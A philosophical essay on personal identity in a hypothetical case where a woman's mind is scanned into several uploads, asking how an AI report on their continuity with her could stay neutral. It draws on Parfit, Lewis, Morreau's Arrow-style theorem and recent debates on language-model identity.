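David Lewis agreed with Parfit that Relation R is what matters, but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters too. He thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages joined by Relation R. Relation R holds between stages, while identity holds between a whole person and itself, so Lewis saw no need to choose between them. On his view, if someone divides, there were two persons all along, who shared their stages until the division. Olson compares them to railway lines that run on the same track before they diverge. If a scan preserves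 Relation R, and we leave C and D aside, then two persons shared Maria's life from childhood, and one is now A and the other is B.

Parfit objected that this gives what matters to "the wrong person". Suppose the first of the two dies soon after the division, and the second lives for many years. Before the division, their shared stage is R-related to the second person's distant future. If Relation R is what matters in survival, the first person has what matters, despite having only days to live.

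His diagnosis separates two ways in which Relation R and identity could coincide:

- Stages are R-related to one another exactly when there is some person they all belong to.
- For any stage of any person, the stages R-related to it are exactly the stages of that same person.

Lewis's account meets the first condition. He also needs the second to show that what matters to each person is that person's own survival, but the second fails in cases of fission. It fails because the shared stage belongs to the person who dies early, yet is R-related to stages that belong only to the other person.

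Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that the shared stage does the thinking for both persons, so it cannot want survival for one and not the other. The closest it can come to an ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). The weak wish comes true even for the person who dies early. The strong wish fails for both, even though the long-lived person got what people ordinarily want.

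Lewis illustrates the weak wish with a kind of insurance from a science fiction novel. A company records a client's mind from time to time, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone satisfied with this arrangement mainly has the weak wish. C, the copy from an older scan, is roughly what such a policy would have given Maria.

The reply makes Lewis's theory consistent, but it gives up much of what he set out to save. He grants that the first person's wish failed if it was for that very person to live on, which is what most people would say they want.

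Lewis's theory still bears on the continuity report, which uses "Maria" only for the earlier person and so seems to assume that there was just one. Lewis would allow this, since he counts persons before a division as one if they are the same up to that time, but he concedes that predictions about them need more care. He could also answer the sister's question with one "yes" for A and another for B, if each continues one of the persons she called Maria.

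### Wholes and their parts

The fission argument is one way to show that a report loses little by leaving out the verdict. Parfit's Argument from Below, on which only the lower-level facts can matter, is another, and it doesn't rely on a case in which a person divides.

In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) sets out Johnston's reply to Parfit. If everything consists of microphysical particles, Parfit's argument implies that only particles can matter. Individual particles have no value, so nothing would matter. Johnston concludes that the argument is faulty, since a whole can matter even if its individual parts do not. Steuwer gives the example of the *Mona Lisa*, which consists of a poplar panel and some pigments bound with oil, though nobody would guess its importance from a list of those materials.

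Parfit answered that he had a closer, partly conceptual relation in mind. Anyone who knows the facts about continuity and understands the concept of a person can work out the facts about persons, so only questions about language are left. Steuwer objects that if this were true just because of what "person" means, it could not have been false. But Parfit allowed that we might have found evidence of reincarnation, which would have given us reason to believe in souls. Suppose instead that events make up a person as clay makes up a statue. A statue is a real thing, which someone can destroy without destroying the clay, so a person would be a real thing too and could matter. To keep his conclusion, Parfit would need to say that persons don't really exist, and Steuwer finds no argument for this in Parfit's work.

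Johnston's objection defeats the general principle that a whole can't matter more than its parts, but it doesn't show that being Maria matters more than having her memories and character. Still, developers who drop the verdict because identity "only" consists in other things need an argument about persons specifically, and the example of the copse doesn't provide one.

Steuwer also argues that moral theory can stay as it is whichever side is right. He considers the separateness of persons objection to utilitarianism. Maria may accept a painful treatment now for her own benefit later, but inflicting the pain on her to benefit her sister is morally different, and a theory that merely adds up benefits and harms treats the two cases alike. Parfit thought that his view of persons weakened this objection. Steuwer argues that continuity is the main thing that matters in Relation R, and that it binds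 together a whole life because it either holds or fails. People who expect to develop Alzheimer's disease would be just as horrified to learn that they will be tortured afterwards, however little they will remember by then. And since real people don't divide, continuity draws the same boundaries between lives as identity does.

This reassurance doesn't extend to uploads. Steuwer sets fission aside as science fiction, but Maria's scans have produced it. Suppose A and C are both continuous with her, and she went through a painful scan for A's benefit. She may have suffered for someone else if identity matters, but if Relation R matters, her sacrifice may be more like saving for her own old age. Steuwer's argument doesn't determine which description a moral theory should use, so the dispute he hoped to bypass remains in the cases an AI reporter would have to describe.

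### Saying nothing without denying anything

Nearly every short way of declining to answer favours some theory. "There is no answer" favours Parfit's. "I don't know whether A is Maria" suggests that there is a hidden fact, as Swinburne believes, though an animalist would say the reporter has all the information it needs to answer. "That depends on what you mean by Maria" treats the question as one about words. Giving the sister only the table is no safer, because she asked a yes-or-no question and may assume that the table covers all there is to know.

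The reporter could do better with a longer wording, saying that the table describes how A is related to Maria but includes no verdict on whether A is Maria. The reporter could add that philosophers disagree about whether these relations determine the answer, whether something else does, or whether there is any answer. Swinburne, Olson and Parfit could each accept all of this, so a reporter can leave out the verdict without taking a side on what persons are.

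The reporter's reason for leaving out the verdict is harder to keep neutral. If Maria's sister asks why she didn't get a yes or a no, and it replies that a verdict would only express somebody's values, it has adopted Parfit's theory. It could instead say that it has no reliable way to tell which theory is true.

Should it then give a probability for each theory? The natural way to combine them is to take each theory T, multiply its probability by the probability that A is Maria if T is true, and add up the results:

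Pr(A is Maria) = Σ Pr(T) × Pr(A is Maria | T)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reporter gives a probability of 0.2 to Swinburne's theory, 0.3 to animalism, and 0.5 to a theory on which "A is Maria" is neither true nor false. On animalism, A is not Maria. On Swinburne's theory, A is Maria only if her soul went with the scan, and nobody has a figure for the chance that it did. The result is a probability between 0 and 0.2 that A is Maria, between 0.3 and 0.5 that A is not, and 0.5 that there is no fact. If the reporter does the same for B, C and D, the four probabilities of being Maria can add up to at most 1 on Swinburne's theory, but they can add up to more on Lewis's, because several answers can be "yes" at once.

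Choosing the weights is a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic. A could say the same things, and B's brain could look the same on every scan, whether or not Maria had a soul of Swinburne's kind, so a model that learns by predicting observations has little evidence for choosing between the theories. Its weights would probably come from people's writing, its raters, or surveys of philosophers. Requiring a number would push the reporter towards simulating humans on a subject where humans disagree. If the model does have such probabilities and the sister asks for them, an honest reporter should give them and explain where they came from, but it doesn't have to volunteer them to stay neutral.

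Conditional statements are more useful and commit the reporter to less. If people are living organisms, B is Maria and A is not. If they are souls, the table is only evidence about identity. If identity consists only of the relations in the table, the sister already has the facts, and any remaining question is about how to describe them. The reporter can state all this without ranking the theories. Its developers would still have to decide which theories to mention, and a family that heard only about organisms and souls might never learn that on Lewis's view they could say that both A and B are Maria.

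## Which relations should the report include?

Maria's sister received a table with columns for memories, traits, brain, body and origin. Philosophers have proposed many other relations between an earlier person and a later being, and the choice of columns affects which of the four looks like Maria's successor, even if every entry is correct. D would come first if the reporter had listed only traits, but the sister would have no reason to consider anyone but B if it had listed only bodies.

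### What each relation adds

Experience memory connects a later being to particular events as Maria lived through them. It is probably the relation most people think of first, but one such link is not enough to make someone the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity and ethics describes implanting one person's memory of walking in Antarctica in someone else, who clearly doesn't become the first person. Memory may not be the link people value most. Parfit said he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

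Intentions concern the future. If Maria had resolved to make up with her brother, and A telephones him, A has carried out her intention, but the table has no column for this. *The practical importance of personal identity* gives the will an even larger role, arguing that special concern and moral responsibility belong with whoever we can control directly through our decisions. Ordinarily we control only ourselves this way, but thought experiments about amnesia and replication seem to show that control and identity don't always go together. Someone who accepts this would ask whether Maria's decisions can move A to act, and might not care how many summers A remembers.

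Beliefs and desires can outlast the memory of how they began. D may still love the sea without remembering the holiday on which Maria came to love it. But friends also share beliefs, desires and character traits. Maria and her sister may agree about politics and both be stubborn without being partly the same person. So a column for beliefs or traits should count only those that A has because Maria had them.

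The brain and body columns match here, since B has both and the others have neither, but they would differ if surgeons moved B's cerebrum into another body. Parfit also gave slight importance to physical similarity, mainly for the few people who are very beautiful. A reporter could easily add a column for whether each being looks like Maria.

Some people care most about an unbroken stream of consciousness. A strict version of this relation seems to fail during dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia. Anyone who thinks this relation is necessary for survival therefore has to explain why those gaps are harmless and the gap during a scan is not. To fill in this column for A, the reporter would also have to know whether A is conscious.

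A life story is a different kind of candidate. In 1996 the philosopher Marya Schechtman proposed that an action or experience is truly a person's own if it fits correctly into the story that person tells of their life. This helps decide which actions and experiences belong to A, but not who A is. All four beings might tell the same story about a childhood by the lake, each as its main character, and we would need facts from outside the story to find out which of them is telling the truth.

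The absence of other successors isn't a relation between A and Maria. Technicians could change A's entry in this column by deleting C, without altering A. The reporter also can't count successors until somebody decides what makes a being a successor. Maria has one if a successor must have her brain, but she may have four if a reliable scan is enough.

In *What Matters in Survival*, Savage (2018) agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, but thinks at most one future being can preserve what does. Savage collects six reasons from other philosophers for wanting a single successor. One is that people find it nearly impossible to imagine themselves in two futures at once. Another is Susan Wolf's question of how anyone could sensibly divide one person's property and obligations among several successors.

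Savage's own theory would add another column. Someone who enters a machine that supplies endless pleasant illusions may remain psychologically continuous, yet many people recoil at the idea. Savage takes this as evidence that what matters includes living in an objective environment and keeping track of it. On this theory, the report should tell the sister whether A spends its days talking to real people or living in an imaginary village.

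### Normal, reliable or any cause

After choosing which psychological links to report, developers still have to decide which causes of a link are acceptable. Parfit's narrow version of psychological continuity requires the normal cause, his wide version accepts any reliable cause, and his widest version accepts any cause.

Parfit explained the narrow version with a climbing accident. A companion shouts something just before a climber falls and loses consciousness, and afterwards tells the climber what it was. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, and his apparent memory may be accurate, but it isn't an ordinary memory because it comes from what his companion told him. The narrow version has a similar rule for character. People's characters can change a great deal as they grow older without breaking continuity, but radical and unwanted changes that someone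 produces by tampering directly with the brain do break it.

A has more than half of Maria's memories and more than half of her traits. Suppose this is enough for strong connectedness. On the narrow version, A is still not psychologically continuous with her, because it lacks her brain. On the wide version it is, provided the scanner was reliable. On the widest version it would be even if the scanner nearly always failed and happened to work this once. A reporter that tells the sister "A is psychologically continuous with Maria" is therefore using the wide or widest version, whether or not its developers realized they were making that choice.

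Parfit preferred the wider versions and suggested why with the example of artificial eyes. A small computer sends signals down a blind patient's optic nerve, giving the patient visual experiences that match what is in front of them. Parfit argued that even if this isn't really seeing, because it has the wrong cause, it is just as good as seeing, both for knowing what is there and for pleasure. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on what sight is good for. Developers who adopted the wide version for this reason would be using a judgment about what matters to decide what "continuous" means.

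In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson examines another ambiguity. Parfit described a sleeping pill that leaves people awake for an hour but makes them forget the second half of it. If only memories count, and a chain of memories must run in one direction through time, then a person in the forgotten half-hour is not psychologically continuous with whoever wakes up the next morning. If this continuity were what mattered, learning that the pill was a sleeping pill should be as bad as learning that it was a fatal poison, which is absurd.

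One could let the chain run back to before the pill and then forward to the next morning. But if chains can change direction, the two people who result from dividing a patient's brain are continuous with each other through that patient. Each would then be justified in caring about the other's future as people care about their own, which Gustafsson also finds implausible.

Maria's older scan raises the same problem. The day after that scan, she had experiences that C will never remember. If chains run only one way, Maria on that day is not continuous with C. If chains can reverse direction, she is, but then A and C are continuous with each other.

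One might reply that beliefs and desires last through the night even when memories don't. Gustafsson thinks that counting such links would let in trivial causal connections unless we also restrict how the links come about. He concludes that psychological continuity could be what matters only if it runs through a continuing brain, which A lacks. He and Parfit could agree about what the scanner did, but Gustafsson's argument relies on judgments about whose future a person is justified in caring about, and Parfit's on judgments about what makes sight valuable.

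### One conversation, many data centres

Philosophers are having a similar dispute about language models. In 2025 the philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that the single character a person seems to be talking to during an afternoon's chat with a language model is an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process one of three successive messages. In his view, only the written record of the conversation connects these steps, much as clinical notes may be all that connects a doctor to their replacement.

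Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running instances of the same model have far more in common than two doctors do. A better comparison would be a new doctor who is a functional duplicate of the old one, with identical memories and dispositions, and who would presumably be psychologically continuous with the old one. They accept that this reply doesn't cover conversations that pass between different models, and for those they argue that the character's mind is not inside any model. They think it may be a real pattern in the conversation, because attributing beliefs and desires to the character is the most efficient way to predict what it will do. If so, the character can continue when a different model takes over, as long as its later mental states build on the earlier ones.

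Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, answer Birch by describing what happens inside the model. A language model stores intermediate results for each token, a word or piece of a word, and uses them when it produces later tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens to predict the 101st token. Some links carry something like an intention. In one experiment they cite, a model writing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word.

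They also ran a small experiment on a model that had drifted, over a long conversation, into talking as if it were conscious. They altered the stored results from its earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the altered model called itself a language model every time, so the links between steps evidently include more than the transcript.

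When a conversation moves to another server, however, the new server usually recomputes the stored results from the transcript. If it runs the same model, the results are almost identical. Beckmann and Butlin think this could be described either as a new instance that begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history or as one instance whose internal states are periodically rebuilt. If a different model takes over, they think the conversation probably contains two minds in succession, whereas Keeling and Street would allow for one continuing character.

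Part of this dispute is about facts, since Beckmann and Butlin point to internal links that Birch left out. But more facts about the servers would not obviously decide between their descriptions. The dispute is still open, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* challenges Birch's claim that a language model cannot be a lasting conversation partner, while *Against Coercion (2026)* asserts that the psychological continuity between a model's computational steps is "robust". *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models (2026)* sets out five rival rules for what a model's "I" refers to. Under one, every running copy of the same weights is the same individual. Under another, a second process running the same conversation is a different individual, and under a third, anything with the same preferences is the same individual.

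The narrow version of Parfit's criterion, which requires continuity to have its normal cause, gives an odd result here. Recomputing the stored results from a transcript is standard practice, so it is arguably the normal cause of continuity in a language model. Rebuilding a person's memories from a record is highly abnormal. But if scans became routine, people might start to call A's recollections memories in the ordinary sense, and A could then satisfy the narrow version too, even though A had not changed.

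Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously a view on which shared character is enough for being the same mind. They compare it to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run parallel copies of an uploaded engineer and wipe his memory every day. The copies have the same skills, temperament and values, but no memories of one another. On this view, they could all be the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin consider the lack of psychological connections a significant disadvantage of the view. A family drawn to it would still look first at the traits column, where D has 18 out of 20.

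### An executor, a judge and a sister

People will also consult the table for different purposes. David Shoemaker (not Sydney Shoemaker, who introduced quasi-memory) argued in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007) that the concerns that make people care about identity are "not univocal" and may each relate to it in a different way. In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), he illustrates four of them with a story whose narrator looks forward to a party (anticipation), worries about what to wear (self-concern), wants to be paid for bricklaying (compensation) and is blamed for punching her boyfriend (responsibility). Philosophers have usually treated these concerns as a single set that depends on psychological relations. Shoemaker thinks that some of our practical concerns do, but that others depend on being the same animal or on human relationships.

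A judge deciding whether to punish A would need the report to include a psychological relation. Maria couldn't have committed a crime without a beating heart, but on Shoemaker's account her heartbeat doesn't help explain what made the crime hers. The explanation has to connect the desires, beliefs and intentions that produced the crime with those of the defendant. The table doesn't list any of these. It shows that A has 12 of Maria's 20 traits, but the judge would want to know whether those include the vindictiveness behind the crime.

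Anticipation also seems to be psychological. If Maria wonders before the scan whether she can look forward to A's first holiday, she is imagining it from the inside, so it matters whether A will experience anything. It may also matter whether the experiences will be hers. Parfit considered quasi-anticipation, modelled on quasi-memory, which wouldn't presuppose identity, but he doubted it was coherent. Concern for one's own future extends further than anticipation. Shoemaker discusses the animalist David DeGrazia's point that people can plan for themselves in a future coma, when there would be no psychology left to continue.

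Shoemaker's story doesn't include inheritance. An executor would first need to know whether Maria is dead. While B is alive, a court would presumably say that she isn't, however few memories B has. If B later died and the law allowed uploads to keep a person's property, Wolf's question would arise, because A, C and D could all claim the house. The executor therefore needs to know whether the body is alive and how many claimants there are, neither of which would help the judge much.

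Grief isn't in the story either, but it is close to what Shoemaker calls social treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a mother who visits her son every day and talks to him, though he is in a permanent vegetative state and has no continuing psychology for her to respond to. She visits because he is her son, and surely not because the same organism is still digesting food. Schechtman's later theory is meant to explain such cases. It treats us as human beings with a characteristic form of life, in which families name, dress and sing to people who can't yet reason, and keep caring for people who have lost that ability. On this theory B is still Maria, even if her sister mourns everything Maria lost in the injury.

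Schechtman would resist Shoemaker's pluralism, since she thinks all these concerns have the same object, a human being living a human life. This is plausible for most people, whose memories, bodies and family ties stay together, but less helpful once those have separated. Schechtman says that if people divided only very rarely, the survivors would not be identical to the original person, because spouses, friends, banks and employers would treat them so differently. If treatment is part of identity, though, the sister's response to the table could affect what belongs in it, since welcoming A into the family would change one of the facts she had asked about.

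Shoemaker's pluralism is a good argument for preferring a continuity report to a verdict, because a single "yes" couldn't serve the judge, the executor and the sister equally well. But it means developers can't choose which relations to include until they know, or guess, what readers want to use them for.

### Agreeing on which facts are relevant

Yudkowsky gives a more general argument about such choices. He imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal. We could predict what both poisons will do without calling one fatal and the other merely dangerous, but we draw the line there because we care much more about brains than about kidneys. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on people's values in this way.

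Yudkowsky then considers a patient whose cerebral cortex has mostly turned to fluid, and asks whether she is still a person and whether turning off her life support would be murder. One person might point out that she can't recognize herself in a mirror, and another that she has human DNA. He thinks no experiment can settle the question until people agree on which facts are morally relevant. Examining her brain is still worthwhile, but the results won't determine how much a working cortex matters morally.

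This example is about personhood and doesn't automatically carry over to identity. Yudkowsky reasons that if someone's brain were gone and only the body remained alive, the result would not be a person, so the person who used to exist must have died. Olson would reject that conclusion because, on his view, an organism can stop being a person and continue to exist, much as someone can stop being a student. If animalism is true, the identity question is not unnatural in Yudkowsky's sense, at least outside borderline cases, because a biologist could find out whether B is the same organism as Maria without knowing what anyone cares about.

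The argument applies much better to the choice of columns. Arbital's *Value-laden* calls a category value-laden if an agent could not reliably determine it without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. Suppose an AI has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a thyroid hormone probably isn't important, but a 5% rise in serotonin that noticeably changed the patient's mood probably would be. An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to determine which one to mention. So "relation worth reporting" is value-laden by this definition, even though "same organism" is not.

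Some words in the columns may be value-laden too. Arbital discusses what would make a simulation of an uploaded brain "adequate". A brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, so no simulation would match its behaviour exactly. People would accept some differences but not epilepsy or psychopathy, so what counts as adequate depends on which differences they mind. If the origin column described A as an upload from an "adequate" scan, it would contain this kind of value judgment.

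Reductionism, as a theory of persons, doesn't determine which relations the report should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists four units that a reductionist could treat as ethically important: human organisms, persons held together by psychological continuity, shorter-lived selves held together by strong connectedness, and momentary experiencers. As a metaphysical theory, reductionism is "officially neutral" between them. Two reductionists could therefore agree about everything that happened to Maria and still want tables that list different relations.

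### A column for every serious theory

Defenders of the continuity report can reply that the developers needn't choose between theories, because they could report a relation from every serious theory of persons. An animalist would find the organism in the table, a follower of Parfit would find psychological links with their causes, and neither could complain that the table favoured the other. This table would be better than the one Maria's sister received, which leaves out intentions, beliefs and consciousness.

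But someone has to decide which theories are serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the belief that persons exist separately from their brains and bodies may be the most popular theory outside philosophy, although only a minority of philosophers still accept it. Developers would probably include the soul if they consulted families, but might not if they consulted philosophers. They could include it and honestly enter "unknown" for all four beings, but they would still have to decide whether to do the same for Chisholm's particle.

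The rows raise the same problem. Carol Rovane, another philosopher the entry discusses, bases her theory on the ethical idea of a person as an agent that can engage with other agents. She concludes that several human bodies could make up one person, and that one body could contain several people. If A and C coordinated their lives closely enough to act as a single agent, a similar theory might count them as one person. A table with a separate row for each being can't represent that possibility, even with more columns.

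Deciding where the list should end is also hard. Psychological continuity alone has three versions of the right cause and two rules about the direction of the chain, which makes six combinations even before deciding whether intentions count. Direct control and Savage's environment would need columns as well. The developers must stop somewhere, and leaving a relation out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

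The developers could choose the relations by a fixed rule, such as including every relation that is necessary for survival according to some published theory. A reporter could apply this rule without knowing what anyone values, which is an advantage over letting it pick the relations itself. But the developers would still have chosen the rule for a reason, presumably because they thought philosophers' theories were a good guide to what families need to know. Sometimes those theories leave out what a family most wants to know. Maria's sister, for example, might first want to know whether A has Maria's voice, and no major theory of personal identity makes a person's voice a condition of survival.

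## Can continuity be measured without deciding what counts more?

Suppose Maria's sister accepts the columns in her table. She reads that D has 400 of Maria's 1,000 memories and 18 of her 20 traits, and asks whether that is enough for D to be psychologically continuous with Maria. Parfit counts connectedness as strong when there are at least half as many direct connections as normally hold over a day. This threshold seems to let the reporter answer by counting connections, which doesn't require a view about what each one is worth.

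### Half of what?

If the normal number of connections is 1,020, one for each of Maria's memories and traits, the threshold is 510. D has 418, or 41%, and fails. But an examiner might instead average the shares of each kind that D has kept, 0.40 of the memories and 0.90 of the traits. That gives 0.65, and D passes.

Counting looks like the more neutral method, because nobody has to choose any weights, but it has weights built in. Maria had fifty times as many memories as traits, so memory makes up 98% of the total and character only 2%. D's result would have stayed between 39% and 41% whether it had kept all of her traits or none of them. Averaging gives memory and character half each. In general, if memory has weight w and character has the rest, D scores

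0.40w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.50w

and reaches one half as long as w is no more than 0.8. A and C pass whatever w is, and B passes only if memory counts for nothing. So the reporter can safely call A strongly connected to Maria, but its answer about D depends on how much memory counts.

It isn't obvious that Maria had twenty traits, either. An examiner could divide each trait into fifty narrower dispositions, such as being stubborn about money or stubborn about directions. If D kept nine-tenths of these, it would have 400 memories and 900 dispositions out of a new total of 2,000. The examiner would then get 65%, the same as the average, without mentioning weights.

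In an endnote to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit grants that there are many ways to count direct connections and that some kinds should count for more than others. He would give extra weight to distinctive connections, the ones that differ from person to person, because all English speakers share a vast number of memories of how to speak English. Suppose Maria knew 20,000 English words and B still knows all of them. If each word counts as a connection, B's score rises from 21% to 96%, so the score barely reflects an injury that destroyed most of Maria's memories of her life.

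Developers could use statistics about other people to measure how distinctive a connection is, without asking what anyone values. But a measure based on rarity would give more weight to Maria's memory of which bay she parked in on a certain Tuesday than to her love for her sister, because nobody else has that memory and millions of people love their sisters.

Parfit distinguishes how much of a person's psychology has continued from how good that is, so one might reply that the reporter measures only the first in Maria's case. He rejects as too crude the view that nine-tenths of the usual connectedness would be nine-tenths as good as ordinary survival. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life, he would be less connected to his earlier self and better off. In the endnote, though, importance is already part of how connectedness is measured.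 He also thinks that connectedness and continuity both matter, and that there is no exact answer to how much each matters compared with the other.

### Counting everything

The reporter cannot avoid choosing which connections to count by counting every respect in which A is like Maria. Satosi Watanabe showed why in the 1960s with his theorem of the ugly duckling. It states that any two different things have the same number of possible predicates in common, so an ugly duckling has as much in common with a swan as two swans have with each other.

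Nelson Goodman gave a simpler version for a world with a finite number of things, n. Suppose every selection of these things counts as a property. Two things share a property when the selection includes both, and each of the other n − 2 things may or may not be included. Any two things therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If the world contained only Maria and her four successors, she would share eight properties with each of them. If we added a teapot, she would share sixteen with each successor and sixteen with the teapot.

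Most of these properties are strange, such as the property of either having Maria's brain or coming from a partial scan, which only Maria, B and D have. We normally wouldn't count this as a similarity between D and Maria, but to exclude it we already have to choose which properties count.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson sets out the assumptions that lead from the theorem to the absurd conclusion that all things are equally alike. Every possible predicate has to correspond to a property, including predicates built with "and", "or" and "not", and the degree of resemblance has to depend only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't.

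Some philosophers say the problem arises because there are infinitely many possible predicates, but Blumson points out that it also arises in a finite world. Others hold that only a few predicates correspond to real properties. David Armstrong, for instance, accepted conjunctive properties but not negative or disjunctive ones. Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other. His solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

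Continuity requires more than resemblance. A must have a property because Maria had it. This requirement rules out some shared properties but still leaves too many. For example, A remembers the lake because Maria did, so because of Maria, A also has the property of remembering the lake or the mountains.

The theorem doesn't show that the weights must express values. Naturalness is different from importance, and a reporter might learn which properties are natural by finding which ones help it predict what A will do. But Maria's sister would learn nothing from a mere total of everything A has in common with Maria, so somebody or something has to give some properties more weight than others.

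### What the brain is worth

The scores so far leave out Maria's brain and body. Suppose physical continuity has weight p, between 0 and 1, and memory and character share the rest equally. B gets 1 for physical continuity and the others get 0. A then scores 0.775(1 − p), and B scores 0.35(1 − p) + p. These are equal when p is about 0.30, and B scores higher when p is larger.

| Weight of physical continuity (p) | A | B | C | D |
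|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.350 | 0.675 | 0.650 |
| 0.20 | 0.620 | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.520 |
| 0.25 | 0.581 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.488 |
| 0.30 | 0.543 | 0.545 | 0.473 | 0.455 |

B goes from last place to first as p rises from 0.23 to 0.30. Few people could say whether they care about their bodies to degree 0.23 or 0.30, and it isn't clear what either number would mean. The weight is easier to judge when converted into memories. On this scoring, one trait is worth fifty memories, and where A and B tie, physical continuity is worth 850. Someone who thinks it is worth more than that should rank B first.

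Leaving physical continuity out of the score sets p to zero, which puts B last. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on which kinds of continuity the developers list and how they divide them. If memory, character and physical continuity each count for a third, B beats A by 0.57 to 0.52. If the developers give the brain and the body separate columns, as in the sister's table, and weight all four columns equally, B wins by 0.68 to 0.39. If they use only memory and character, weighted equally, A wins by 0.78 to 0.35.

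B's brain is also injured. If an examiner scored it at 0.8 instead of 1, p would have to be about 0.35 before B overtook A. Parfit's physical criterion requires only that enough of the brain survive to be the brain of a living person. That makes the score all or nothing, though a neurologist might prefer a percentage.

### A comparison that needs no weights

A and C can be ranked without settling any of this, because A has more of Maria's memories than C (950 to 800) and more of her traits (12 to 11), and neither has her brain or body. Whatever weights the three relations have, A's lead over C is

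0.15 × (weight of memory) + 0.05 × (weight of character),

which can't be negative unless one of the weights is. So no non-negative weighting puts C above A. Philosophers and economists say that A dominates C. The result doesn't depend on adding up shares, either. Any rule on which more of a relation never makes a being less continuous with Maria will rank A at least as high as C.

The continuity report succeeds here. The reporter can say that A is at least as continuous with Maria as C is in every respect listed, and both a follower of Parfit and an animalist can accept that claim.

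This works for only one of the six possible pairs, A and C. B has the brain, so none of the others dominates it, and it has too few memories to dominate any of them. D has more traits than A or C but fewer memories. If the developers dropped the physical columns, the facts would look more decisive than they are, because A, C and D would all dominate B and four of the six pairs would have a clear winner.

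Adding a column can have the opposite effect. Suppose Maria had made ten plans, and C has carried out nine of them, D six and A three. If a column for plans carried out is added, A no longer dominates C.

### A ranking that goes round in a circle

With that extra column, the reporter might try ranking the uploads by majority, counting one as closer to Maria than another if it does better on most of the relations. A, C and D all have zeros in the physical columns, so only memory, character and plans can separate them. A beats C on memory and character, C beats D on memory and plans, and D beats A on character and plans. So A is closer to Maria than C, C is closer than D, and D is closer than A, and no ranking of the three fits these results.

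Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, uses a case with the same structure, which the Marquis de Condorcet made famous as a voting paradox. Morreau uses it to criticize the idea of overall similarity, on which David Lewis and others had built theories of causation, possibility and identity. He argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in different respects into a useful overall comparison.

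Another rule would rank the relations by importance and use the less important ones only to break ties. If memory comes first, the rule never produces a circular ranking, but a being with 951 of Maria's memories and none of her traits would be closer to her than A is. Morreau calls such a rule dictatorial, because greater similarity in one respect outweighs any amount of difference in all the others.

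He then proves that this is no accident of the rules he has tried. The proof adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* entry explains, Arrow showed that no procedure can turn people's preferences into a collective ordering while meeting certain conditions. Morreau puts respects of similarity in the place of voters. Applied to the uploads, his assumptions are these:

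- The overall ranking is complete and consistent. Any two beings can be compared, and if A is at least as close to Maria as C, and C as D, then A is at least as close as D.
- If one being is at least as close to Maria as another in every respect, it is at least as close overall.
- Which of two beings is closer overall depends only on which of them is closer in each respect, and not on any third being.
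- The rule has to work for every pattern of facts, with three or more beings to compare.

If all of these hold, one respect is a "dictator", meaning that whichever of two beings is closer to Maria in that respect is at least as close to her overall as the other.

The proof starts with D as the least like Maria in every respect, so D comes last overall. We then change the facts one respect at a time, moving D from last to first in memory, then in character, and so on, until D is first in every respect and therefore first overall. At every stage D is at the top or the bottom in each respect, and Morreau shows that it must also be at the top or the bottom overall. If D were in the middle, below A and above C, we could change the facts so that C beat A in every respect, without altering how either compares with D. A would still be above D, and D above C, so A would be above C. But C can't be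 below A if it beats A in every respect. So D must jump from last to first overall in a single step, and the respect that changes in that step is the dictator, even for comparisons that don't involve D.

Morreau shows that when only two beings are compared, numerical scores add nothing to their ranking if the scale is like Celsius, with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. On such a scale, we can relabel the two scores as 0 and 1 whether the gap between them is 550 memories or one. Knowing that A leads D by 550 memories then gives the reporter no more information than knowing that A leads.

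### Ways out of the theorem

Morreau thinks a scale without a fixed zero is right for similarity, because similarity can't be entirely absent, but he says this assumption is where to look for a way to avoid a dictator. Maria's figures have a fixed zero, since an upload can have none of her memories, and a fixed maximum, since it can have all of them. That is why the averages worked without a dictator. If D had 900 memories instead of 400, it would still be behind A on memory and ahead on character, but its average would be higher than A's, at 0.90 to 0.775. The size of the gap matters, so averaging breaks the rule that only the order in each respect counts.

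*Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013) draws a weaker conclusion than Morreau does from the same theorem. On this view, overall similarity can't depend on comparisons in each respect alone, but it might still make sense given further assumptions about how to measure the respects. The averages for Maria depend on one such assumption, that losing a tenth of her memories and losing a tenth of her character are losses of comparable size.

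The ranking depends on how the reporter combines the shares as well as on the scale. If the reporter multiplied the shares instead of adding them, a single zero would make the total zero. A, C and D all have a zero for physical continuity, so B would come first if physical continuity counted at all. When the reporter adds the shares, physical continuity has to be worth 850 memories before B overtakes A.

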